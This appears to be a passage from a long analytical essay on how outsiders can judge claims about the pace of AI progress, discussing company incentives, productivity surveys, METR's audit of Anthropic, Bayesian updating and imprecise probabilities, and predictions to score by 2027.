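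Todd's rule is less useful for long forecasts. Amodei also said in 2025 that AI would quite likely be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. If leaders' long forecasts take one to three times as long as predicted to come true, as their short ones do, this could happen at any time from 2027 to 2034. A reader who already thought AGI might come in the early 2030s learns little from that range. We also have no good evidence that the same factor applies, because none of the leaders' longer forecasts about AGI has come due.

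### Motives to exaggerate and to understate

Goldman gives an example of how interests can affect even published research. Among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference could arise without anyone lying, because researchers with a stake in the outcome may choose different questions or stop checking when they like the answer.

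AI companies have reasons to exaggerate. They need investors to pay for computing power years before it earns a profit, and politicians listen more to people who seem to be building something important. Redwood Research notes that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that his forecast had come true and that progress was fast. Redwood worries more about leaders who won't admit their errors than about bold forecasts, partly because Anthropic's plans for reducing risk depend on people trusting what it says about its models' capabilities.

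There are also reasons to understate progress. Rapid progress invites regulation and can trigger a company's own safety rules, such as Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated in the technical document accompanying Mythos Preview that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period began. It concluded that AI had not doubled the pace, mainly because the people behind the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

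Anthropic's second argument in that document was weaker. It wrote that even if AI had caused the speed-up, earlier models would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview. Redwood Research objected that if weaker models had caused a large speed-up, a stronger one should cause a larger one. Anthropic reported that its later model, Mythos 5, was on the expected trendline for ability at AI research, and that METR's testing was consistent with this. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not doubled its pace, but acknowledged in its private report that it might have.

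So Anthropic's head has overstated progress in interviews, while the company has leaned towards lower figures in documents where a safety threshold was at stake. The two motives would produce this pattern, although a simpler explanation is that people are more careful in writing. Redwood Research believes Anthropic's precise claims in such documents because more people check them. Some of those claims also run against the company's commercial interest. For instance, when staff reported that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, Anthropic investigated and found that the model's contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared.

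An outsider can ask which error would have suited the speaker. A leader's date for a future ability is probably too early, and a company's estimate that puts it just below its own threshold may be too low. METR depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models, which may give it a reason to avoid contradicting them. Its estimate for Anthropic is more credible because it was higher than the company's public one despite that dependence.

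### What staff report about their own productivity

Some of the most quoted insider evidence is people's impressions of their own work. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI, and the average answer was about 4 times. METR (2026) describes this survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55. Part of the gap may come from what "four times as productive" means. It could mean that AI is as valuable as having everybody work four times as fast without it, or as having four times as many employees, which is worth less because large teams are harder to coordinate. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The last is the easiest to estimate but tends to give the highest number, because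 people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

The two sides also disagreed about how much higher staff productivity would speed up progress. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to make its staff about 40 times as productive to double overall progress. Greenblatt thought a factor of about 5 would be enough. His formula resembles Cotra's, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and with better methods supplying two-thirds of progress, which means a factor of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. For a factor of 40 to only double progress, the exponent would have to be about 0.25. Anthropic has not published its calculation.

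METR's later assessment of Anthropic allows a rough check of Greenblatt's April guess. If AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by October, his formula implies that staff were about 3.7 times as productive. That is far above his guess, but less than a third of the factor of 12 that staff reported in informal polls in the autumn. If progress was only 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused the whole increase, the formula implies that staff were about twice as productive. Better models had also arrived since April, so Greenblatt may have been right about Mythos Preview.

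In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR criticized Anthropic for relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not automate research. METR also objected to the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

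METR distrusts self-reports because of its own experiment in early 2025, which randomly assigned whether 16 experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion, their factor of 4 would shrink to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether people who use much better tools every day make the same error.

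METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks and the new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the 95% intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

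METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore left out the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have driven people away. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

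METR's latest survey avoids that problem but again relies on impressions. From February to April 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display in an hour instead of a week, but the display might not matter much to the project. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

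On two or more of the questions, seven people reported that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented. Workers put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's experiment from around the same time found a loss, though among different people.

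METR's Thomas Kwa tried to avoid self-reports. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then in a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and people also produce code they don't really need, so Kwa settled on about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with him.

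The following table converts all these results to the same unit, in which 2 means twice as productive and a number below 1 means a loss:

| Estimate | People | Method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 experiment | 16 programmers | Measured time | 0.84 |
| Late 2025 experiment | Returning programmers | Measured time | 1.22 |
| Late 2025 experiment | New programmers | Measured time | 1.04 |
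| 2026 survey, value | 349 technical workers | Self-report | 1.4–2 |
| 2026 survey, speed | The same workers | Self-report | 3 |
| Greenblatt | Anthropic staff | Informed guess | 1.55 |
| Kwa | Anthropic staff | Amount of code | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's poll | Anthropic staff | Self-report | 4 |

The measured gains are much smaller than the reported ones, but the measurements come from older models and other workplaces. For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, a figure between 1.5 and 3 seems most plausible. The staff poll is good evidence that AI was helping, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

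### What silence reveals

Companies also influence outsiders by what they leave out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that buyers can learn from a seller's silence. Suppose sellers have goods worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally common, and each can prove the value for free. If nobody offers proof, buyers will pay the average, $50, so every seller with something better gains by proving it. The remaining goods are then worth only $25 on average, so sellers with goods worth more than that also offer proof. This continues until only sellers with worthless goods stay silent.

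By this reasoning, an AI company making exceptional progress would prove it to investors, and a company that offers no proof probably has nothing exceptional to show. But the argument assumes that proof is free. If proof costs $20, a seller with a $40 item nets $20 by proving its value, which is no more than buyers pay for unproven goods, whose average value is $20. Sellers whose goods are worth less than $40 will therefore stay silent, so silence still suggests lower value but not necessarily the lowest.

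The better an AI company's news is, the more the company probably loses by proving it. Convincing evidence of a better training method may show competitors how to copy it, and the best methods are the most valuable to copy. Suppose that proof costs a seller 60% of what the goods are worth. If all sellers stay silent and buyers pay $50, even a seller with a $100 item would keep only $40 after proving its value. No seller gains by being the first to offer proof, so buyers learn nothing about quality from a seller's silence.

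The argument also works only if the audience agrees on what counts as good news. Investors want to hear that progress is fast, but a regulator may find that alarming, so a silent company could be hiding disappointing results from investors or rapid progress from the regulator. A company also can't disclose what it doesn't know, and Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed to their progress.

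OpenAI and Google haven't published an assessment like METR's of Anthropic, and that is therefore weak evidence of slow progress. Companies do sometimes release unflattering information. OpenAI and Google themselves released the internal data that Naam used to argue that AI's abilities at real work fall far short of the forecasts.

An outside assessment makes disclosure less risky for a company, because the evaluator can publish a verdict without revealing the company's methods. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding a single overall figure than for withholding a description of a training method. If several companies allowed such assessments, one that refused would look more suspicious than it does now.

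### Whether the insiders' alarm was enough

Mowshowitz argues that outsiders didn't need METR's assessment to know what the hidden data showed. He writes that people with access to it were "already shouting from the rooftops" that AI was advancing dangerously fast. He was surprised that so many others were surprised, including METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. He changed his own views only slightly.

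He is right that the warnings deserved more weight than many people gave them. Treating the leaders' dates as somewhat early would have been closer to the truth than dismissing them as advertising. Some figures were also public. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

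But insiders' alarm is evidence of faster progress only if they would have been less alarmed had progress been slower. In 2025, during the period METR used as its slower baseline, Anthropic was already forecasting Nobel-level AI by early 2027. Its leaders would probably have kept warning about rapid progress in 2026 whether or not the pace had doubled. Employees also see the same internal results and discuss them every day, so a hundred worried colleagues are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached the same conclusion independently.

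The companies' messages were also mixed. In the same summer that Mowshowitz heard alarm, Anthropic's official position was that AI had not doubled its pace of research. METR's staff knew these public statements as well as anyone, and many had talked to people at the companies, yet the internal data still changed their minds. Mowshowitz thinks their surprise shows they had misjudged the earlier evidence. It is at least as likely that they could tell from the alarm which way things were moving, but not whether the pace had risen by a tenth or doubled.

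## How to set a probability for a claim one cannot check

An outsider who has heard the insiders' warnings and read METR's verdict still has to decide how strongly to believe that AI is progressing faster than forecasters expect. The best evidence is secret, and the companies may never publish it. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person in this position should suspend judgement, give a range of probabilities, or choose a single number despite the thin evidence.

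### Suspending judgement or giving a range

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with two examples. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, one should be about 83% confident that the next toss will land heads. But if a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, nothing in the evidence seems to favour 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object is toothpaste.

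The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that many questions about the distant future were like this, including when a new invention will become obsolete. He wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The philosopher Isaac Levi added that people may refuse to give a number because they have concluded, after careful thought, that any particular number would be arbitrary, and not because they are timid. This is the best argument for suspending judgement. It also matters in practice, because a made-up number looks just like a measured one and readers will calculate with both in the same way.

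The philosopher James Joyce thinks a person with unspecific evidence should give a range containing every probability the evidence doesn't rule out. Unlike a single number, a range can show how much the person knows. Someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times might give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and someone who knows nothing about a question might also answer 50%. With ranges, the first could answer 49–51% and the second 10–90%.

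### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks a perfectly rational person always has a single probability for a claim, although two such people might choose different numbers on the same evidence. His argument uses two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow". Someone offers you Bet A and then, immediately after you accept or reject it, Bet B. You know about both bets in advance, you care only about the money, and you learn nothing about the weather between the two offers.

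| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B only | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5 whether or not it rains, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone who assigns a single probability to rain can avoid this mistake. Bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one bet is worth taking at any probability.

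If your probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%, neither bet is clearly good or bad. On average, Bet A gains $12.50 if the chance of rain is 10% and loses $5 if it is 80%, while Bet B loses $7.50 at 10% and gains $10 at 80%. It seems you may reasonably refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B, even though taking both would earn you $5 whether or not it rains.

You could avoid this by always betting according to the middle of your range, 45%. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. You would have to pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and evidence too vague to justify a belief of exactly 45% is also too vague to justify that exact price.

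Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with a range can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks that Elga has not proved his case. You can avoid the loss by choosing a plan for both bets before the first one. At every probability in your range, taking both is $5 better than taking neither, so you can rule out refusing both. If you then refuse Bet A, you take Bet B.

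Elga rejected this solution. Bet B pays the same whether or not somebody offered you Bet A a minute ago, so he thinks a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. But this assumes that a rational person must judge every choice separately, and it isn't obvious why they should if they know the whole series in advance. Ranges therefore seem defensible, though they require more care than single numbers because you have to remember your earlier choices to avoid contradicting them.

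Another disadvantage of ranges is that nobody can score them properly. A good scoring rule rewards forecasters for saying what they believe. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says either 50% or 90%, so she does best by reporting her belief. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, build on a proof that no rule can reward honesty in this way for ranges. They see this as a problem for Joyce in particular, because he also argues that beliefs are rational to the extent that they are accurate.

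For questions about AI, a practical compromise is to calculate with one number and then repeat the calculation with others that seem reasonable. If the answer hardly changes, the choice of number didn't matter much, but if it changes a lot, the forecaster should report the whole range of answers.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 30% equals odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The rule is:

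odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change the probability, however dramatic the evidence is.

Suppose a reader, before seeing any results, gives a probability of 30% to the claim that experts' forecasts of AI progress run systematically late. The experts in the 2022 tournament had given the Olympiad gold medal an 8.6% chance, which was its actual chance if they were well calibrated and too low if they run late. Nobody can look up how much too low, so the reader has to assume a figure for the higher chance, say 40%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40/0.086, or 4.65, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.99. That is a probability of 1.99/2.99, or 67%.

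Of the three inputs, only the 8.6% comes from data. The next table shows the answer for other assumptions:

| Starting probability | Gold medal had a 20% chance if experts run late | 40% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 34% | 44% |
| 30% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 50% | 70% | 82% | 87% |

Everyone in the table should become more confident that experts predict AI progress later than it happens, but one surprise can't make them agree. Two people who start at 10% and 50% and both assume a 40% chance end up at 34% and 82%, which widens the gap between them from 40 to 48 percentage points.

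The standard way to update a range, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update every probability in it separately, so 10–50% becomes 34–82% after the gold medal. The main problem with suspending judgement completely is that evidence then barely narrows the range. Someone who starts with every probability from 0.1% to 99.9% has a range of about 0.5% to 99.98% after the gold medal, and it would still be very wide after several more surprises. Someone who wants to learn from evidence therefore has to rule out some extreme probabilities at the start.

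The calculation also assumes that the reader didn't pick the gold medal because it was a surprise. Suppose experts had made 20 unrelated forecasts of 8.6% each, and the reader heard only that at least one of the events had happened. That would be true 83% of the time if the experts were calibrated, and almost always if they tended to predict progress too late. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, and the probability would rise from 30% to just 34%. The tournament's organisers reported all four of their AI results, so the reader can give the medal more weight than that, and much more than a striking miss shared on social media.

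### When two misses count as one

The same experts gave a 21.4% probability to the best score achieved on MATH, a test of competition math problems. If we also assume that this score would have a 50% chance if AI progress is faster than experts forecast, the likelihood ratio is 2.3, and the probability that progress is faster rises from 67% to 82%.

That is correct only if the two results are independent. Otherwise the reader has to ask how probable the MATH score was for someone who already knew about the gold medal. Both results concern mathematics, and one improvement in how models reason could have produced both. Even calibrated experts who failed to foresee that improvement would then have missed twice. The figures for related results in this table are all assumptions:

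| Relation between the two results | Chance of the second if experts run late | Chance if they are calibrated | Likelihood ratio | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 82% |
| Partly the same cause | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 75% |
| Almost entirely the same cause | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 68% |

In the last case, the second miss adds only one percentage point.

The difference between independent misses and misses with a shared cause grows with more results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts had given a 25% chance to the actual score on MMLU and 43.5% to the one on QuALITY. Suppose those chances would be 50% and 60% if experts tend to forecast progress too late. Four independent misses would then raise the reader's probability that experts have this tendency from 30% to about 93%. If the four misses had almost entirely the same cause,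 the probability would rise to about 70%.

A second surprise adds the most evidence if it probably had a different cause from the first. A surprise in AI companies' revenue therefore adds more than one on another mathematics test, because a training method that raises test scores doesn't automatically bring in paying customers. Revenue still isn't fully independent of test scores, since better models help with both.

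### Correcting an error twice

The 67% applies to the experts of 2022, so a reader using today's forecasts needs to know whether experts still predict dates that are too late. Many forecasters have already made large corrections. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022, AI researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, and that a year later they expected it in 2025. Their median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between the same two surveys. Sarma and colleagues add that the researchers' median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in 50 years. Their estimate later fell to about five years, but the forecast date then moved about two years later in the year to February 2026.

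Someone might have decided in 2022 that researchers' dates for human-level AI were ten years too late. In 2023 the researchers moved their date 13 years earlier, so still subtracting ten years from the new date would correct the same error twice.

The calculation can include this possibility. If there is a 50% chance that experts who predicted too slow a pace in 2022 still do, and a 10% chance that experts who were calibrated then now predict too slow a pace for some new reason, the probability that today's forecasts are too slow is 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.1, or 37%. Raising the 50% to 80% makes it 57%. Both results are below the 67% probability that the old forecasts were too slow, so confidence about the old forecasts doesn't justify the same confidence about the new ones.

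The evidence on whether people correct enough is mixed. The researchers' new date for Python code was still too late, because AI could write it by 2024 and perhaps in 2023. But Cotra may have corrected too much in March 2026, when she raised her time-horizon forecast for the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100. METR's November results are much closer to 24 hours.

### What an insider's word is worth

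Bayes' rule also applies to insiders' statements that nobody outside a company can check. How much such a statement should change a reader's estimate depends on how likely the insider was to say it even if it were false. For example, a reader might start with a 30% probability that a company's pace of progress has roughly doubled.

The company's head says in an interview that progress is astonishingly fast. If the head would say this 95% of the time when the pace had doubled and 85% of the time when it hadn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.12, and a reader who gave doubling a 30% chance should raise that to 32%. An engineer at the same company who rarely speaks in public might say the same thing 40% of the time if the pace had doubled and 8% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio would then be 5, and hearing it from the engineer should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 68%. All these percentages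 are assumptions, but the first pair is probably more realistic for Anthropic's leaders, who were already making bold forecasts before the company sped up.

The reader would learn more if the company's head unexpectedly said nothing. The chance of silence would be 5% if the pace had doubled and 15% if it hadn't, so the probability of a doubling would fall from 30% to about 13%. Silence can be fairly strong evidence against a claim that someone nearly always makes, even though hearing the claim is only weak evidence for it.

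### An audit with hidden grounds

METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence than a company's statement but worse than published data. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A reader therefore has to allow for the possibility that the auditors misread what they saw or that the company influenced their reading.

An invented example shows how this affects the likelihood ratio. If the pace has doubled, the company would say so 90% of the time, and if it hasn't, 60% of the time. An independent auditor would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The auditor depends on the company's staff to explain the data, so assume a 25% chance that the audit simply reproduces the company's view. The chance that the audit reports a doubling is then:

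- 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 90% = 82.5% if the pace has doubled
- 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 60% = 22.5% if it hasn't

With open data, other researchers could repeat the analysis. If they exposed half of an independent auditor's false alarms, the 10% would fall to 5%.

| Evidence that the pace has doubled | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The company's word | 1.5 | 39% |
| An audit with hidden grounds | 3.7 | 61% |
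| Open data | 16 | 87% |

The audit's value depends mostly on how independent it is. The reader would give the claim a probability of 77% if there were no chance that the audit reproduced the company's view, and 51% if that chance were 50%.

METR appears fairly independent, since it had publicly criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report and its November estimate was higher than the company's public one. The higher estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because an auditor who merely repeated Anthropic's private estimate would also have said about 2. METR's verdict was also less definite than the auditor's in the example, since METR would not have been surprised by 1.3. The 61% is therefore a rough guide to the value of such an audit, not the probability that Anthropic's pace has doubled.

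### Counting one report many times

METR published its assessment on November 5, 2026. Scripps News ran an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the same day. Lorica summarised the findings on November 6, Mowshowitz on November 9 and Brinsa on November 10. Lifland and colleagues also used them on November 10 to revise the *AI 2027* team's forecasts. A reader could have seen the same estimate in six places within five days.

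If the reader treated these as six separate audits, each with the example's ratio of 3.7, their probability would rise from 30% to 99.9%. The correct probability is still 61%, because the other five would have repeated METR's estimate whether it was right or wrong.

A commentator adds evidence by checking something or bringing new facts. For example, dprkay redrew METR's graph with different models included, which showed how much the result depended on a few of them. Lorica considers the central finding significant, but his opinion is useful mainly to readers who trust his judgement of such reports. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate as an input to their new dates, so those dates can't confirm it.

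Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice when forecasts have been revised. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment moved many people towards earlier dates. A survey of those people would show a shift in expert opinion, and a reader who didn't know the cause might take it as new evidence that METR was right. Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are independent methods, and that the signal is stronger because all have moved towards earlier dates. But survey respondents and people who bet on forecasting sites all saw ChatGPT and the models that followed it. Their agreement is still evidence, but weaker evidence than if each group had learned about AI from a different source.

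### When missing evidence counts

Sceptics sometimes argue that progress can't have sped up because public data don't show it. This is a good argument only if the data would probably have shown a speed-up by now.

For example, a reader might give a 30% probability to the claim that the field's pace doubled three months ago. Because companies release few models and measurements are noisy, the reader might assume that public data would reveal such a recent change only 10% of the time, and would give a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The chance of seeing no sign is then 90% if the pace doubled and 95% if it didn't. A reader who sees no sign should therefore lower the probability only from 30% to 29%.

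The result is very different for a doubling that supposedly happened two years ago. If there was a 90% chance that public data would have revealed it by now, the lack of any sign should reduce its probability from 30% to about 4%. Secrecy therefore can't explain the lack of evidence indefinitely. It also isn't evidence of a hidden speed-up if the companies would have kept the same information secret whatever the pace of progress.

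### Swinging with each release

The *AI 2027* team's forecasts show how hard it is to judge the size of an update. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, the team moved its dates earlier by about a year and a half. In August, it reported that its dates had hardly changed and it was somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, it moved them earlier again because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

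Each change had a reason, and people who publish forecasts every few months will seem to change their minds more often than people who don't. Dates also exaggerate changes of mind because, as Mowshowitz points out, a small difference in how fast exponential progress accelerates can greatly change when something happens. Still, a forecaster can check whether their probabilities move too much.

A reasonable person can't expect their next update to go in a particular direction. If someone at 30% expects next month's news to take them to 50%, they should be at 50% now, because they already believe the news is coming. The total movement they should expect is also limited. If a probability starts at p and eventually reaches 0% or 100%, the squares of the changes along the way should add up, on average, to p(1 − p).

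For someone who starts at 30%, the squared changes in their probability should add up, on average, to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, by the time the question is settled. Going from 30% to 60% after an impressive release and back to 30% after a disappointing one adds 0.18. Doing the same again brings the total to 0.36, and the question is still unsettled. A person may have good reason to exceed the average on one question, because the news can point first one way and then the other. But someone who exceeds it on question after question is overreacting to each release.

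In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats that people should have believed the companies' warnings sooner, but he also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. A person who ignores the news for months and then accepts it all at once can easily react both too late and too much.

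It helps to decide before a release what each view predicts. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back at arguments that AI progress would be very fast that year. If they had been right, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by then. Instead, it had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. This was evidence for a modest speed-up but against a very large one. Someone who had made no prediction could have read the results as support for either side.

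### How far the expert panel moved

Members of the LEAP expert panel changed their minds much less than the *AI 2027* team did. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is the most important technology of a decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is the most important of a century, such as electricity; and level 9 is the most important of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

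The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and also reported the change among the public. To see how strong the evidence must have seemed to each group, assume that only two outcomes are possible, level 7 and level 9. An average of 7.86 then means a 43% chance of level 9, and 8.06 means 53%. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would produce each change:

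| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 1.5 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 2.4 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | 1.4 |

The implied ratios for the public and the experts are almost the same, even though the public's average changed much less. The public started closer to the bottom of the assumed range, where the same evidence moves an average less. Superforecasters moved furthest on both measures and halved their distance from the experts, as one would hope given that they had underestimated AI more in 2022.

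Whether a ratio of 1.5 was too small depends on how closely test scores are connected with effects on society. Over those nine months, models improved faster on several measures than the panel had forecast. If such results had a 75% chance in a world heading for level 9 and a 50% chance in one heading for level 7, the ratio was 1.5 and the experts reacted correctly. If the chances were 80% and 20%, the ratio was 4, and the experts' average should have risen by about 0.64 instead of 0.20.

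The lower ratio seems more reasonable for this question. Electricity was a level 8 technology, so technical progress could be very rapid in 2026 even in a world that stops well short of level 9. AI also had not yet had a large effect on output or employment. So the experts' small revision is not good evidence that they ignored the news. A forecast of the next year's test scores should have changed much more.

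The average also hides large individual changes. About 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI progress, so the news alone is unlikely to have caused so many large changes in opposite directions. Some people had probably reconsidered the question or just answered it differently the second time. The clearest sign of a real shift is the change in which level people thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and that level replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice among superforecasters.

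The survey closed on May 11, 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the panel answers the same question again and its average rises by only another 0.2, the experts will find so small a change harder to defend.

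## How to forecast and decide while the question is open

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She meant that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. No company is going to try this, so her forecast will be hard to score. It is also hard to judge whether progress is faster than experts expect, because the best evidence is secret. But people on each side also disagree about smaller questions, and published results will settle some of those within a year.

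A broad question often contains several that need different answers. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson separated how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating without extra computing power. He became much more confident that automation will come soon, but only moderately more confident about the acceleration, because it requires three things. Better models must do more research work, a shortage of computing power must not hold up that work, and the work must keep producing better models. Evidence about one of these may not help in judging the other two.

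### Predictions to score in a year

People who say progress has outrun most forecasts and people who say it is on schedule disagree mainly about the past. Both expect fast gains in 2027, so next year's results won't show which is right. But they can help distinguish three possible futures: fast progress at most kinds of work, fast progress only at work that is easy to check, and a general slowdown. The probabilities below are illustrations for readers to replace with their own before new results appear.

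| Observation by the end of November 2027 | Latest value | Fast and broad | Fast but narrow | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR measures a 50% time horizon above 150 hours | 27 hours | 85% | 80% | 15% |
| OpenAI's agents finish over 70% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help | 46% | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| The task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time in real work passes one hour | About 12 minutes | 80% | 20% | 15% |
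| METR's staff find at least one AI-designed evaluation useful | None | 85% | 35% | 40% |
| A model meets Epoch AI's employee standard on office tasks | None | 60% | 10% | 10% |

The 12 minutes is OpenAI's internal figure, cited by Naam, who finds that a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times as long. OpenAI's agents finish almost half of tasks that last two to four hours, so the tasks they can handle are much shorter when they have to be reliable.

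Suppose the first two events happen and the other three don't. To score each future, multiply the probabilities of the actual results under that future, using 100% minus the stated probability for each event that didn't happen. The fast and broad future scores 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.40, or about 0.009. The narrow one scores 0.22 and the slowdown 0.02. A reader who began with equal chances for all three would now give the narrow future 87%. That figure is too high if one weakness, such as poor judgement, caused all three failures.

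The wording of each prediction needs as much care as its probability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ten weeks later it reported the 46% success rate on much shorter tasks. Both can be true, because an intern gets help and needs to manage only some of the long tasks, but a sceptic would have set a harder test. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders can judge whether it meets that goal only if they agree beforehand on what would count and what to do if OpenAI stops publishing the relevant figures.

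Five predictions can distinguish views that differ sharply, but not forecasters who nearly agree. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's squared error is lower by only 0.01 on average, but luck typically shifts the difference by about 0.09 on a single question. It would take about 340 unrelated questions for her expected lead to reach twice the typical effect of luck. The most useful predictions are therefore those that are 80% likely on one view and 20% likely on another.

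### Mixing two trends

A forecaster may be unsure which of two trends will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecasts a return to the slower pace by 2027, but describes the recent growth as suggestive of AGI within about three years.

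Starting from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, two years at the slower pace would give 243 hours and two years at the faster pace 2,700. Assume that if the pace were known, the result would have an 80% chance of falling within a factor of two of that number. Let w be the probability of the faster pace. The mixed forecast is then:

P(below x) = w × P(below x, if fast) + (1 − w) × P(below x, if slow)

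This gives the following forecasts for November 2028, in hours:

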